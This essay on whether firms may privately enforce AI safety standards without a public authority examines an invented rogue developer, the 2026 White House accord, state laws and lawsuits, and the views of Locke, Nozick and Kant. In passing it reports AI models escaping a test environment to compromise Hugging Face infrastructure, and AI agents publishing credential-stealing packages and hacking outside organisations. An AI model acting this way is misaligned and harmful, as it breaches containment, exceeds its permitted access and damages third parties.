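# The legitimacy of private enforcement of AI safety standards without a public authority

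## What private enforcement means when no public authority acts

Private enforcement of AI safety standards is enforcement by firms, associations or individuals who act without power granted by a state. President Trump in effect endorsed the idea on 29 September 2026, when leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. He called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", since their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) that it remained unclear that day how anyone would enforce the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as making industry self-regulation Washington's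 formal response to a run of AI safety failures.

Police officers have powers that other people lack. A state grants them those powers under laws they did not write, and they answer to courts for how they use them. The companies received no such powers in September. This raises the question of what the others may do if one of them breaks a safety standard, and by what right. A more practical question is whether such an arrangement can last with no state behind it.

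### Standards, sanctions and the right to enforce

A safety standard is a stated requirement on the building, testing, securing or release of an AI system. A legislature, a trade body or the company itself can write one. Several leading developers have published a developer framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the steps it will take when it finds them. A sanction is a disadvantage that one party imposes on another because the other broke a standard. A cloud company that drops a customer over unpaid bills is not imposing a sanction, because its reason is the debt rather than a broken standard.

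Enforcement means getting people to keep to a standard by finding breaches and responding with sanctions or prevention. Much of what is called AI oversight stops after finding the breach. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, observes that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. The paper reserves the word "control" for the ability to detect a problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it in time to change the outcome. Enforcement is somewhat broader because it also includes penalties after the event, but it does not include a critical report that nobody acts on.

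A public authority is a body entitled to make, judge and enforce rules for everyone in a territory, on behalf of all of them. A trade association may also make rules, judge breaches and expel offenders, but it is not a public authority because it binds and speaks for only its members.

Legitimacy means the right to enforce. People often confuse it with whether enforcement does good or whether people accept it, and social scientists add to the confusion by commonly using "legitimacy" to mean acceptance alone. A shopkeeper who locks a thief in the cellar for a month may reduce theft on the street and win the neighbours' approval, but has no right to imprison anyone. A court can have every right to pass a sentence that does no good and that most of the town resents. The six companies' signatures are evidence that those companies accept the accord, but they do not settle whether it will make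 AI safer, and they give the signatories no rights over a developer that never signed.

Legitimacy also differs from legality. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, recalls that some international lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate". Russia later cited those arguments to justify its annexation of Crimea and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If enforcers can give themselves the right to enforce, anyone can claim it, including those the first enforcer would least want to use it.

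### Developer D and five responses

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Developer D has published a framework in which it promises not to release any model that can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, unless adequate safeguards are in place. D's newest model fails the test for that capability, and the safeguards are not ready. D releases the model anyway. Consider five responses:

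(a) D's own board halts the release under the framework.

(b) An outside certifier withdraws the certificate it had given D.

(c) The cloud company that rents D its computers, acting alone, ends D's contract.

(d) D's suppliers and rivals agree together not to deal with D.

(e) A rival disables D's systems by force.

What changes along the list is mainly how much of the response D agreed to beforehand, and what way out D has left.

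When D's board acts, the company is keeping a promise about its own product through its own officers, and no outsider imposes anything on it. Hardly anyone would doubt the board's right to do this, but a board may not use that right while competitors keep going. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

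The certifier is an outside body that D has invited to certify that D or its system meets a standard. If that statement becomes false, the certifier can withdraw it, which takes away nothing that belonged to D. D loses something only if customers, insurers or investors notice the withdrawal and change their behaviour, so the sanction has no effect if none of them cares about the certificate.

With the cloud company, D loses something it needs to operate, so the terms of the contract and the number of other suppliers now matter. If the contract allows the cloud company to leave on notice, it has only declined to keep helping. Otherwise, it has broken an agreement to punish D for breaching a standard that the company may have had no part in making. Either way, D can look for computers elsewhere, and it will probably find them in a market with many sellers.

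An agreement among suppliers and rivals to refuse D collectively, which competition lawyers call a group boycott, is meant to prevent that escape. Each participant does no more than the cloud company did, but together their refusals may leave D unable to operate at all. Some of those judging D would also be rivals who stand to gain its customers if they find it in breach, which is a reason to distrust their verdict even when it is correct. The signatories of the White House accord, five competing developers and a major supplier of chips, are the sort of group that could arrange such a refusal.

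The rival that disables D's systems forces D to comply, without any basis in contract or consent. This is the plainest form of coercion (coercion also covers some threats, and whether a refusal to deal can ever be one is disputed). In the United States, it would be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against computer intrusion. But force is the only response on the list that works against a D that has a compliant board, owns its data centres and does not care what anyone thinks. If the test result was right and an attack is close, force could do a great deal of good. Someone who thinks the rival still has no right to use it is relying on the distinction between doing good and having the right to do it.

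All five responses also assume that D's model really did fail, but tests can be wrong. A developer can normally challenge an official penalty in court. If D disputes a decision by its own certifier or a group of its competitors, it has only whatever appeal they choose to offer and any claim it can establish under contract or competition law.

### The public law that already exists

As of December 2026, some public authorities do act on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Public action is most nearly absent at the federal level in the United States, where no binding regime for frontier safety exists. Members of Congress have circulated drafts, including one from a Republican and a Democrat in the House that would have set state AI laws aside for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September,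 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By mid-November Congress had still not regulated AI, though ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) noted that this might change now that Democrats had won control in the midterm elections.

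Three states have gone ahead despite what *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as active federal opposition.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar framework and reports; file a disclosure statement before developing or deploying a model in the state |
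| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement from 2027; framework and yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 |

A survey of state laws by the policy group Center Forward (2026) gives the date for California, and the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives those for New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a staggered start, so the only audit requirement among the three laws is still more than a year away.

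As it will stand in 2028, the Illinois act would cover D if D had revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. D would have to comply with its framework as well as publish it, so the release would break the law, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. D would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it released the model, so the failed test should become public. Private parties cannot sue under the act. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives these details and describes the core requirements in California and New York as substantially the same.

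The law is binding, but D chose the threshold, and the same release would have complied had D set it somewhat higher. No official has to approve the release either. The disclosure statement that Illinois requires before a developer may operate in the state covers who the developer is and who owns it. A $1 million penalty is also less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company that the law counts as large. The states penalise D for breaking its own promise but have not written a standard for D to meet. This is a form of state backing, meaning anything a state does to give force to private enforcement, and it mostly strengthens D's board.

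These laws may also not cover some serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its accompanying proposals for California explain why SB 53 will often not cover such an incident. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident apply only after physical harm has occurred. The law also covers only models above the 10^26 threshold, and public data do not show whether the model mainly responsible for the breach was above it. California's governor has since ordered recommendations for a wider definition.

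The state laws still matter. Researchers at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center think that California, New York and Illinois may end up setting a national standard in practice, since developers are likely to follow the strictest common rule everywhere. Even then, the rule would require developers to disclose information but would not create a power to forbid what they do.

Europe has a public enforcer for frontier models. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, and the European Commission alone enforces these duties. The act has weaknesses, which the Institute for Law & AI explains at length. The act's drafters defined "serious incident" with finished AI systems in mind, so harm to "property" seems to mean harm to physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission reads the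 term more broadly, but its guidelines do not bind the courts. The act applies to models on the EU market, and it is unclear whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the Commission's AI Office, but it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The AI Office has since sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report relayed in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on the small blog Bot Mutiny.

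### Why the gap is also international

If Congress filled every one of these gaps, D would face a full public authority at home, as would any foreign developer that wanted to sell in the United States, but not a developer abroad that served only its own market. Governments can regulate only within their borders, while AI developers compete across them. A company that dislikes its own country's rules may also look for a more permissive country.

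International agreements do little to make up for the lack of a public authority. Chesterman describes them as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding, and cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven wealthy countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined none. Attention has also drifted from safety. The first summit in the current series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was about AI safety. The 2025 meeting replaced "safety" with "action" in its name, and many attendees thought it was more like a trade show.

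States keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, as Chesterman insists, but no authority stands over all the developers at once. Philosophers call the condition of people who share no public authority a state of nature. D answers to public authorities in Sacramento and Brussels, but it is in something close to a state of nature with a rival on the other side of the world. Private enforcement has a practical attraction here, because a chipmaker can refuse to sell to its customers wherever they are, which may be well beyond the reach of any one country's statute.

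### Lawsuits that ask a court to act

Lawyers already use "private enforcement" in a different sense, to mean private lawsuits that enforce public law. In a prominent example, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July breach and a string of other attacks by AI agents that came to light after it. The plaintiffs want a court order to stop the companies from developing their most advanced models further. They rely on California's general law against unfair business practices, and argue that the companies' conduct is also a public nuisance. As of 13 November, no court had ruled.

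The nonprofits are private plaintiffs trying to stop AI developers, but their suit is a request for public enforcement, as any lawsuit is. A judge decides whether to impose anything on the companies, whereas in the collective refusal and the rival's attack the private parties decide for themselves. The companies may answer the case and appeal, and any order would come from the state, which can punish disobedience. The suits that Florida and a group of eight other states have brought against OpenAI differ only in that the plaintiffs are public.

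A request for a court order can matter before the court rules. In September, Florida asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing does not prove that the request caused the pause. If it did, the pressure came from the court's power to grant the request, and a certifier or competitor has no such power to draw on.

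The nonprofits also reject the premise of the President's remark, arguing that no industry is "granted the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". That is advocacy, and it goes too far if it means that companies need a legislature's permission to hold themselves to standards. D's board can halt a release without anyone's permission. The claim is much stronger against companies that propose to police one another, because the lack of a law against a practice does not give anyone authority over third parties. Joint restraint also has legal risks. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit, reported by CBS News, in which the plaintiffs allege that the four developers being sued for refusing to stop (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business) made an illegal agreement to slow AI development.

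## The view that anyone may enforce: Locke and Nozick

The nonprofits that sued the leading AI developers in November complain that nobody granted the industry a right to regulate itself. The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who share no government need no such grant, because each of them already has the right to punish wrongdoers. Governments, in his view, may punish only because people handed this right over to them. If he was right, everyone still has the right to enforce AI safety standards as long as there is no public authority over AI.

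### Locke's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A law of nature binds everyone, whether or not they have a government. It forbids people to harm one another in life, health, liberty or possessions, and its basic purpose is to preserve mankind.
2. This law would be "in vain" if nobody had the power to enforce it, so somebody may.
3. In the state of nature, nobody has natural authority over anybody else.
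4. So if anyone may enforce the law, everyone may.

Locke called this a "very strange doctrine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* notes that his contemporary Samuel Pufendorf thought punishment made no sense without an established legal order. The weak point in Locke's argument is the claim that a law with no enforcer is in vain, since people who want to do right can follow a rule that nobody may enforce. The claim is more plausible if the law is meant to keep people alive, as Locke thought, because such a law fails if murderers can safely ignore it. Locke also argued that anyone who breaks the law of nature becomes a danger to mankind in general, which gives everyone a stake in stopping them. He challenged his readers to explain why countries may punish foreigners for crimes on their soil, though the foreigners had no part in making the laws, unless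 everyone has a right to punish.

This argument assumes that everyone is equal, which counts against any special role for the leading developers. If the argument allows OpenAI to punish developer D for releasing the dangerous model, it also allows a two-person start-up, a Chinese laboratory and an angry hacker to do so.

The view also supports enforcing fewer rules than developers might like. It lets everyone enforce the law of nature, not standards written by companies, so breaking an AI safety standard justifies enforcement only if it also wrongs someone. Releasing a model likely to kill people plausibly wrongs them, but publishing a risk report a month late does not wrong anyone.

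Two American developers are not in a state of nature with each other merely because Congress has passed no AI safety law. The philosopher A. John Simmons reads Locke's state of nature as a relation between particular people who have not agreed to let the same legitimate government settle their disputes. A person can therefore be in a state of nature with a foreigner but not with a neighbour. In Locke's theory, people who join a political society transfer their power to punish to its government, which is also responsible for dealing with outsiders. Taken strictly, the theory leaves a company with no general right to punish domestic or foreign rivals.

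Locke allowed a people to take back its power from a government that betrayed it, for example by preventing the legislature from meeting or by attacking citizens' rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not list slowness to regulate a new technology among the grounds for doing so. A Lockean case for private enforcement therefore has to treat the lack of a safety law as equivalent to the lack of a government. That is a large assumption, and even someone who grants it has to say how far the right to enforce extends.

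### Limits and defects

Locke set narrow limits on this right. Enforcers must act as "calm reason and conscience" dictate, in proportion to the offence, and only for reparation or restraint. Victims and their agents may recover what the victims lost, while anyone may punish enough to discourage further offences.

Scholars disagree about whether Locke also thought that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it. Simmons thinks he combined the two ideas, since Locke wrote that an enforcer may "retribute" to a criminal what is proportionate. The political theorist Alex Tuckness replies that seventeenth-century writers often used that word in theories that rejected retribution. Suppose D recalls its model within a day and installs proper safeguards. On Tuckness's reading, enforcers could then do only what was needed to repair any losses and deter D and others. On a retributive reading,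 they could still penalise D for the time before the recall. D's rivals could not, on either reading, permanently cut off its computers to take its customers.

Locke admitted that private enforcement works badly. Sections 124 to 126 of the *Second Treatise* list three things that the state of nature lacks: a settled and known law, a known and impartial judge, and the power to carry out a just sentence. The American philosopher Robert Nozick writes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who judge their own cases give themselves the benefit of the doubt, overestimate the harm they have suffered and punish too harshly. Those they punish then feel wronged and retaliate, and neither side can end the feud in a way the other can rely on.

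D's case could have all three defects. Its rivals may disagree with D about what counts as expert-level help with a biological weapon, they have a stake in the verdict, and they may be too weak to stop D. Locke saw these defects as reasons to set up a government. He did not conclude that private enforcers had no right to enforce, although Kant later came close to that conclusion.

### Danger or forfeiture

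*Simmons on Locke* (Green 2014), a set of notes for a seminar on punishment, gives two possible sources for Locke's right to punish. One is a natural right to preserve mankind, which allows people to punish because punishment protects lives. The other is forfeiture, by which criminals lose their right not to suffer the kinds of harm that punishment involves.

Simmons prefers to explain the right to punish by forfeiture. He objects that preserving mankind cannot explain a right to punish every crime, and many petty thefts threaten nobody's survival. He also rejects Locke's argument about foreigners, because Locke could have said that visitors tacitly consent to the laws of the country they enter. Simmons adds that if everyone had a natural right to punish, a state would not need its citizens to give it one. Green does not see this as an objection, since Locke can accept that a state, like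 everyone else, already has the right.

The choice between these grounds matters for AI. Preserving mankind is a reason to act against D as soon as its model is dangerous, even if D were blameless. Forfeiture applies only once D has violated somebody's rights. Since nobody has yet come to harm, anyone who relies on forfeiture must show that creating a risk can itself violate someone's rights. Nozick, who sketches a forfeiture view of his own, tried to work out when it does, as part of a longer argument about how private enforcers could turn into something like a state.

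### From private protection to a dominant association

Nozick was answering anarchists, who held that no state could keep its monopoly on force without violating people's rights. He began with individuals in Locke's state of nature and tried to show that a minimal state could emerge from their choices without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights.

People first agree to defend one another. This keeps everyone always on call, and a quarrelsome member can drag the others into any dispute by claiming to be a victim. So they start to hire firms that specialise in protection. These firms adopt procedures for finding out who is right, partly to avoid the cost of fighting for clients who are in the wrong.

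Two firms will sometimes reach opposite verdicts on a dispute between their clients. If they fight and one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each is stronger near its own base, clients move or switch until each firm has its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they agree on a court to settle the cases on which they differ, to avoid constant, damaging battles. In each case almost everyone in an area ends up under a single system, which Nozick calls the dominant protective association. Protection tends towards monopoly because its value depends on how strong a firm is compared with its rivals. A car is still useful when a neighbour has a better one, but a weaker firm may be unable to protect its clients against the strongest.

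Independents, who refuse to join the association, keep Locke's right to punish anyone who wrongs them, including the association's clients. The association has no special right to stop them, because people who join together only pool the rights they already had. But each client has a right to resist an unreliable or unfair procedure, and the association can exercise that right for all of them. If an independent decides who is guilty by reading tea leaves, anyone this method endangers may stop him.

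Nozick holds that people may forbid only procedures much more dangerous than their own and must tolerate those roughly as safe, because each person's favourite method will look too risky to somebody. They may also demand enough information to judge whether a procedure is reliable, and may resist the procedure until they get it.

Independents have all these rights too, but only the dominant association is strong enough to act on its own view of which procedures are reliable. It will tend to approve of its own procedures, and it prohibits independents from using methods it distrusts on its clients. Nozick calls the result a *de facto* monopoly because, although the association claims no exclusive right, nobody else can exercise the same right against it.

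The prohibition leaves independents exposed, because a client who robs one of them no longer has to fear punishment by the victim. The independents might never have punished an innocent person, so Nozick concludes that the association's clients must compensate them for this disadvantage. The cheapest way to do this is usually to protect them against the clients, at a reduced price if they cannot afford the full price. On his account, an association that both holds the monopoly and provides this protection is a minimal state.

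### What D has done wrong before anyone is hurt

Most AI safety standards forbid risks rather than completed harms. Nozick admits that theories of natural rights handle risk badly. He considers a simple test, which multiplies the probability *p* that an act will harm a person by the size *H* of the harm. The act violates that person's rights if the result reaches some threshold *T*:

*p* × *H* ≥ *T*

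Choosing *T* is difficult. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so there is no smallest harm to use as the threshold. If *T* were the loss of a penny, hardly anyone could drive a car, since every journey puts other people at some risk of death.

The test also measures risk one person at a time, which is a serious weakness when a disaster could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D's release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would kill a million people at random. The expected toll is a thousand deaths, but each of the world's eight billion people has only about a one-in-eight-million chance of dying. A threshold high enough to allow ordinary driving might also allow this release. Nozick noticed a similar problem with pollution. A factory that costs every American twenty cents does great damage in total, but no single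 victim has reason to sue.

Nozick does not rely on the threshold alone. A society can respond to a risky act in three ways. It can forbid the act and punish it even if nothing goes wrong, allow it if the agent compensates anyone who is actually harmed, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone exposed to the risk. One reason to forbid an act is fear. Most people would be afraid if a stranger announced that he might break their arm next month and pay them $2,000 for it, even if they thought $2,000 was a fair price. A rule allowing such attacks would also frighten people who were never attacked, and nobody would compensate them. Other reasons are that some injuries cannot be compensated, and that an agent may be unable to pay.

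These grounds seem to make a strong case for forbidding D's release. People fear engineered diseases, D could not pay compensation for a million deaths, and the dead could not receive it. But they support a ban only in general terms and do not establish how likely an attack must be before D may no longer take the risk. Nozick concedes that nobody had produced a satisfactory theory of where to draw that line. A written safety standard could set one, but its drafters would have to choose it themselves because the law of nature does not specify it.

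Another difficulty is that D's model kills nobody unless a terrorist decides to use it. Nozick considers a similar problem in discussing when one country may attack another first. If country Y has started the countdown on a weapon with a small chance of conquering country X, X may act in self-defence, because Y need make no further decision for the harm to occur. X may not attack merely because Y is growing stronger and might later choose to attack, even if the probability of conquest is the same. Nozick suggests that people may not forbid an act that would be harmless without some further decision to do wrong. He notes that this version of the principle would protect someone who publishes the plans of bank alarm systems. He leaves open whether people may forbid acts clearly intended only to help others do wrong.

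This distinction separates three kinds of AI risk that safety standards often treat together:

| What the developer does | Nearest case in Nozick | May others forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a model that could itself attack people or computer systems | The weapon with its countdown running | Yes, if the risk is high enough |
| Releases a model that could help a terrorist | The published alarm plans | Unclear; his principle as stated would protect it |
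| Trains a more capable model that it might later misuse | The country that is growing stronger | No, unless training is a planned step towards misuse |

OpenAI's models did the damage themselves in the July breach of Hugging Face, so Nozick's argument would support action against a developer that knowingly ran a high risk of another such escape. It gives less support for action against D, whose standard concerns misuse. This difference seems to be a fault in the principle. A chemist who leaves a canister of nerve gas on a park bench has endangered people even though someone else must open it, and D likewise knows roughly what its model could do and who might want it. Nozick himself denies that one person's full responsibility leaves none for others, so a terrorist's full guilt for an attack would not show that D was innocent. Showing that others may stop D by force would still take a further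 argument.

The rule about growing stronger is easier to defend, and it would prevent the leading developers from stopping a newcomer from catching up merely because it might one day be reckless. Nozick is nearly as strict about "preventive restraint", which means restricting people now to reduce the chance that they will violate rights later. He requires those who impose it to compensate people for the disadvantages it causes them, and thinks this leaves "little, if any, scope" for doing it legitimately. A forced pause in training would face the same objection unless the training run was dangerous in itself.

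Nozick thinks that neighbours who forbid a factory's dangerous process owe its owner no compensation if the owner has other profitable ways to work. They would owe compensation to someone who lost their only way of earning a living. D can sell its other models, so on this view it could not claim compensation for a blocked release, even of its most profitable product. A start-up with a single model might have a better claim.

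D has also broken a promise, but on Nozick's view that does not by itself give anyone the right to force D to keep it. Nozick rejects the claim, made by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that someone who is owed an obligation has the right to force the other person to perform it. Suppose I refuse to promise you anything until you have promised not to force me to keep my word. You agree, and then I promise. I now owe you what I promised, but you may not force me to deliver it. Companies that insist on calling their safety commitments voluntary are making much the same reservation. The White House accord could likewise be morally binding without giving any signatory the right to force another to comply.

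### Who may judge D, and who may punish it

Nozick limits who may punish D, even if D has done wrong. He proposes that if people know an act would violate someone's rights unless some condition holds, they may not do it until they have established, from the best feasible position, that the condition holds. Punishing D would violate its rights unless D is guilty, so a rival that disables D's servers because of a leaked test score acts wrongly, even if the score later proves correct. Others may punish the rival, but only after investigating its conduct with the same care.

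This principle weakens the equality in Locke's argument, because even if everyone has the right to enforce, few people are in a position to use it. An independent evaluator with access to D's model is in a much better position to judge it than a rival reading about it in the news. D knows the most, but it would be judging its own case. If D locks evaluators out, the best feasible position may be to rely on what they can learn from outside, and D cannot fairly complain that they failed to run tests it refused to allow.

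Better access would not settle how cautious the judge should be. Courts often follow some version of the maxim that it is better for several guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Nozick points out that individuals would choose different ratios, because each weighs the danger of wrongful punishment against the danger of becoming a victim, and he doubts that the law of nature contains the correct one. With AI, D may lose months of revenue to a false alarm, but strangers may die if a danger is missed. Many members of the public would rather hold back ten harmless models than release one deadly one, but D's investors might disagree.

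People who disagree about a verdict can look for a procedure to settle it, but they may disagree about the procedure too, and Nozick thinks this can go "all the way up the ladder". Each side may even believe fighting is better than accepting a wrong decision. People can also disagree about the rules themselves. Libertarians who shared nearly all of Nozick's principles disagreed about whether copyright was legitimate, so two protective firms could fight over a pirated book. Developers agree far less about which AI capabilities are too dangerous to release.

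Because Locke gives everyone an equal right to punish, D could also be punished several times for the same offence. Suppose that D deserves to lose access to computers for a month. If three suppliers each ban D for a month, one after another, D loses access for three months, although no supplier has exceeded the limit. A rule that only the first enforcer may act would not help much. Harsh enforcers would race to be first, and D could arrange for a friendly company to impose a token penalty before anyone else did. Nobody would clearly have the authority to show mercy, either.

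Nozick's best suggestion is that everyone concerned might have to act jointly, or jointly appoint someone to punish. He observes that this would require some institution for making joint decisions within the state of nature. The right to punish would also be held jointly rather than individually, unlike any other right in his theory. This brings the view that anyone may enforce close to the view that only a common body may.

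Reparation is simpler, because only the victim or someone acting for the victim may collect it. If D's model did cause deaths, rival developers could not take money from D in the victims' name without permission from the victims' representatives.

### Could the leading developers form a dominant association?

The six companies that signed the White House accord resemble Nozick's evenly matched firms, which tire of fighting and agree on a common court, so they might seem to be forming a protective association. But it was unclear at the signing how anyone would enforce the accord.

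Unlike a developers' consortium, Nozick's associations work for potential victims, who hire them and can leave if the service is poor. The consortium's members are the companies whose products create the danger, and the people whom D's model threatens never hired it. Under Locke's theory the consortium would not need their permission to punish D, since anyone may punish. But it would lack a dominant association's best claim to special standing. According to Nozick, an association that acts for nearly everyone has a greater entitlement to punish than a small one, because more people have authorised it. Only six companies have authorised the consortium.

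A consortium also has less power than Nozick's association. Governments forbid it to use force, and a foreign developer with its own supply of chips could ignore it. Nozick considers boycotts of an "outlaw" protective firm and thinks they would work only on very optimistic assumptions about what the firm could keep secret and what each participant would give up. Even among American developers, then, a consortium would dominate only those that could not manage without its members.

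The signatories might reply that a company that never signed still benefits from their restraint and should therefore share the burden. Hart and the American philosopher John Rawls defended a principle of this sort, which Rawls called the principle of fairness. Nozick objects with an example in which your neighbours have set up a public address system and assigned each resident one day a year to entertain the street. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts, but you never asked for them and would rather keep your day. He thinks the neighbours cannot oblige you to take your turn by giving you benefits you did not request.

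The example is persuasive about broadcasts but less relevant to AI, because an outsider that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk as well as failing to contribute. That risk would be a reason to stop the outsider whether or not the signatories had restrained themselves. The principle of fairness would matter mainly for burdens with little direct connection to danger, such as a fee to fund shared research. Nozick's argument is a strong objection to imposing those burdens on a company that never agreed to them.

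If a consortium still became dominant, it might forbid a small developer to enforce its own standards against members, on the ground that the developer's tests were unreliable. Nozick would require the members to compensate the developer, most naturally by investigating its complaints against them and acting on the results. A consortium that banned outside enforcement and then ignored outsiders' complaints would have no defence under his theory.

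But compensation is not enough for legitimacy. Although it makes up for what the small developer loses through the ban, it does not show that the consortium's tests are better or give the consortium's judgement any authority that the small developer's lacks. Nozick concedes that a dominant association has no entitlement to be dominant, though it is entitled to use its power, much as a restaurant is entitled to serve the customers who choose it. He also distinguishes the right to stop procedures that really are defective, which everyone has, from the power to stop those one believes to be defective, which only the strongest party can safely use.

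The weakness is greatest when the strongest party is wrong. If the consortium halts a safe model because of a faulty test, it has violated the small developer's rights by Nozick's own principles, and the developer may resist, though it will probably lose. The consortium would also decide how much compensation it owed. Nozick accepts that an association might simply fail to pay, so his argument depends on people generally doing what morality requires. Locke's complaint about people who judge their own cases also applies to the dominant association, and no one else is strong enough to correct it.

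## The view that only a public authority may coerce: Kant and his successors

Locke and Nozick worried that private enforcers would be biased, badly informed or too weak, and better enforcers would ease those worries. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought a problem would remain even if every enforcer were honest, careful and right about the facts, because no private person is entitled to make rules for others and force them to obey. He made this argument in the *Doctrine of Right*, first published in February 1797 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*).

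### A will that binds everyone

Kant starts from the claim that everyone is born with an equal right to freedom, by which he means independence from the constraint of another person's choice. A servant whose master never gives an unwelcome order is still not free in this sense, because the master could give one.

Section 8 of the book, which an old English translation calls the *Science of Right*, applies this idea to property. The argument runs roughly as follows:

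1. If I claim a field as mine, I claim that everyone else must keep off it and that I may force them to. They had no such duty before.
2. The rule must be mutual. I have to respect what others claim, and nobody has to respect anyone's claims without a guarantee that others will do the same.
3. My will alone cannot create this duty, because other people would then be subject to my choice.
4. Only a common will that binds everyone alike, and has the power to back its rules, can create the duty and provide the guarantee. Kant calls life under such a will the civil state.

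Kant writes, in the translation that Wolff (2011) quotes, that "a unilateral Will cannot serve as a coercive law for everyone". He adds in section 9 that even if everyone else agreed to deprive one person of a possession, that agreement would still express only a unilateral will. So even if every other developer in the world agreed on a safety standard, they would have no right to force it on D.

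In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter on Kant's political philosophy, Ripstein (2009) argues that property is only the simplest example and that the same reasoning covers every power to make, enforce and apply rules. He finds a separate problem with each power, and solving two of the problems would still leave the third.

### Rules, assurance and judgement

Many ordinary acts limit what other people can do. Simmons, the Locke scholar, gives the example of buying a rare stamp that other collectors were saving up for. Ripstein replies that the purchase disappoints the collectors but gives them no new duty, since they already had a duty not to take the stamp when somebody else owned it. A developer that beats D to market likewise only disappoints D. But developers that forbid D to release a model until it passes their test claim to impose a new duty on D, and D can ask who gave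 them the power to do so. They may agree on rules among themselves, but in a state of nature any member whose aims change may leave, and the others have no right to hold it to the rules.

The problem with enforcement is a lack of assurance. If I leave your property alone while you remain free to take mine, my restraint serves only your purposes. Ripstein argues that nobody can owe such one-sided restraint as a matter of right, though a generous person might choose it. Suppose D's rivals demand that it stop training larger models for a year but give no guarantee that they will stop too. If D complied, it would give up its position for their benefit, and on Kant's view they may not force it to do so.

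This argument applies only to property, contracts and other rights that people acquire, not to the right over one's own body, which everyone has from birth. D therefore cannot say that it may endanger people's lives until its competitors stop doing so. The demand for assurance is a stronger objection to standards that impose a burden without preventing a definite danger, such as a minimum budget for safety research.

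The remaining problem is that somebody has to judge how a rule applies, since a second rule about how to apply the first would need a third, and so on without end. Suppose D has promised "adequate safeguards" in its framework. D may believe its safeguards are adequate because they block nearly all dangerous requests, while a rival believes they are inadequate because a determined expert could get round them, and both may be sincere. More detailed wording would help only until somebody invented a new way round. If the rival could settle the matter, D's rights would depend on the rival's judgement, but if D could settle it, everyone else's safety would depend on D's. In Ripstein's account, a court can make mistakes, but its decision is final because it has public authority to decide for everyone.

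Nozick would let whoever is best placed to know the facts do the judging, but for Kant knowledge is not enough. An evaluator with complete access to D's model might be right every time and still have no authority to order D to do anything, just as a brilliant law professor cannot sentence a burglar. Kant says in section 44 that this problem exists however well disposed people are, because each person does what seems right to them and nobody has to defer to anyone else's opinion.

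The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes also starts from a state of nature in *Leviathan* (1651), but the problem he saw there was a lack of security. He thought that without a power strong enough to frighten everyone, whoever kept a promise first would risk being cheated, so people would break agreements and attack one another out of fear. A group of developers powerful enough to make the whole industry comply might provide that security. Hobbes also thought that people who submit to a conqueror out of fear are bound by their submission, so he would have had less reason than Kant to ask how the group gained its power. For Kant, the group would still be a private will that happened to be stronger than the others.

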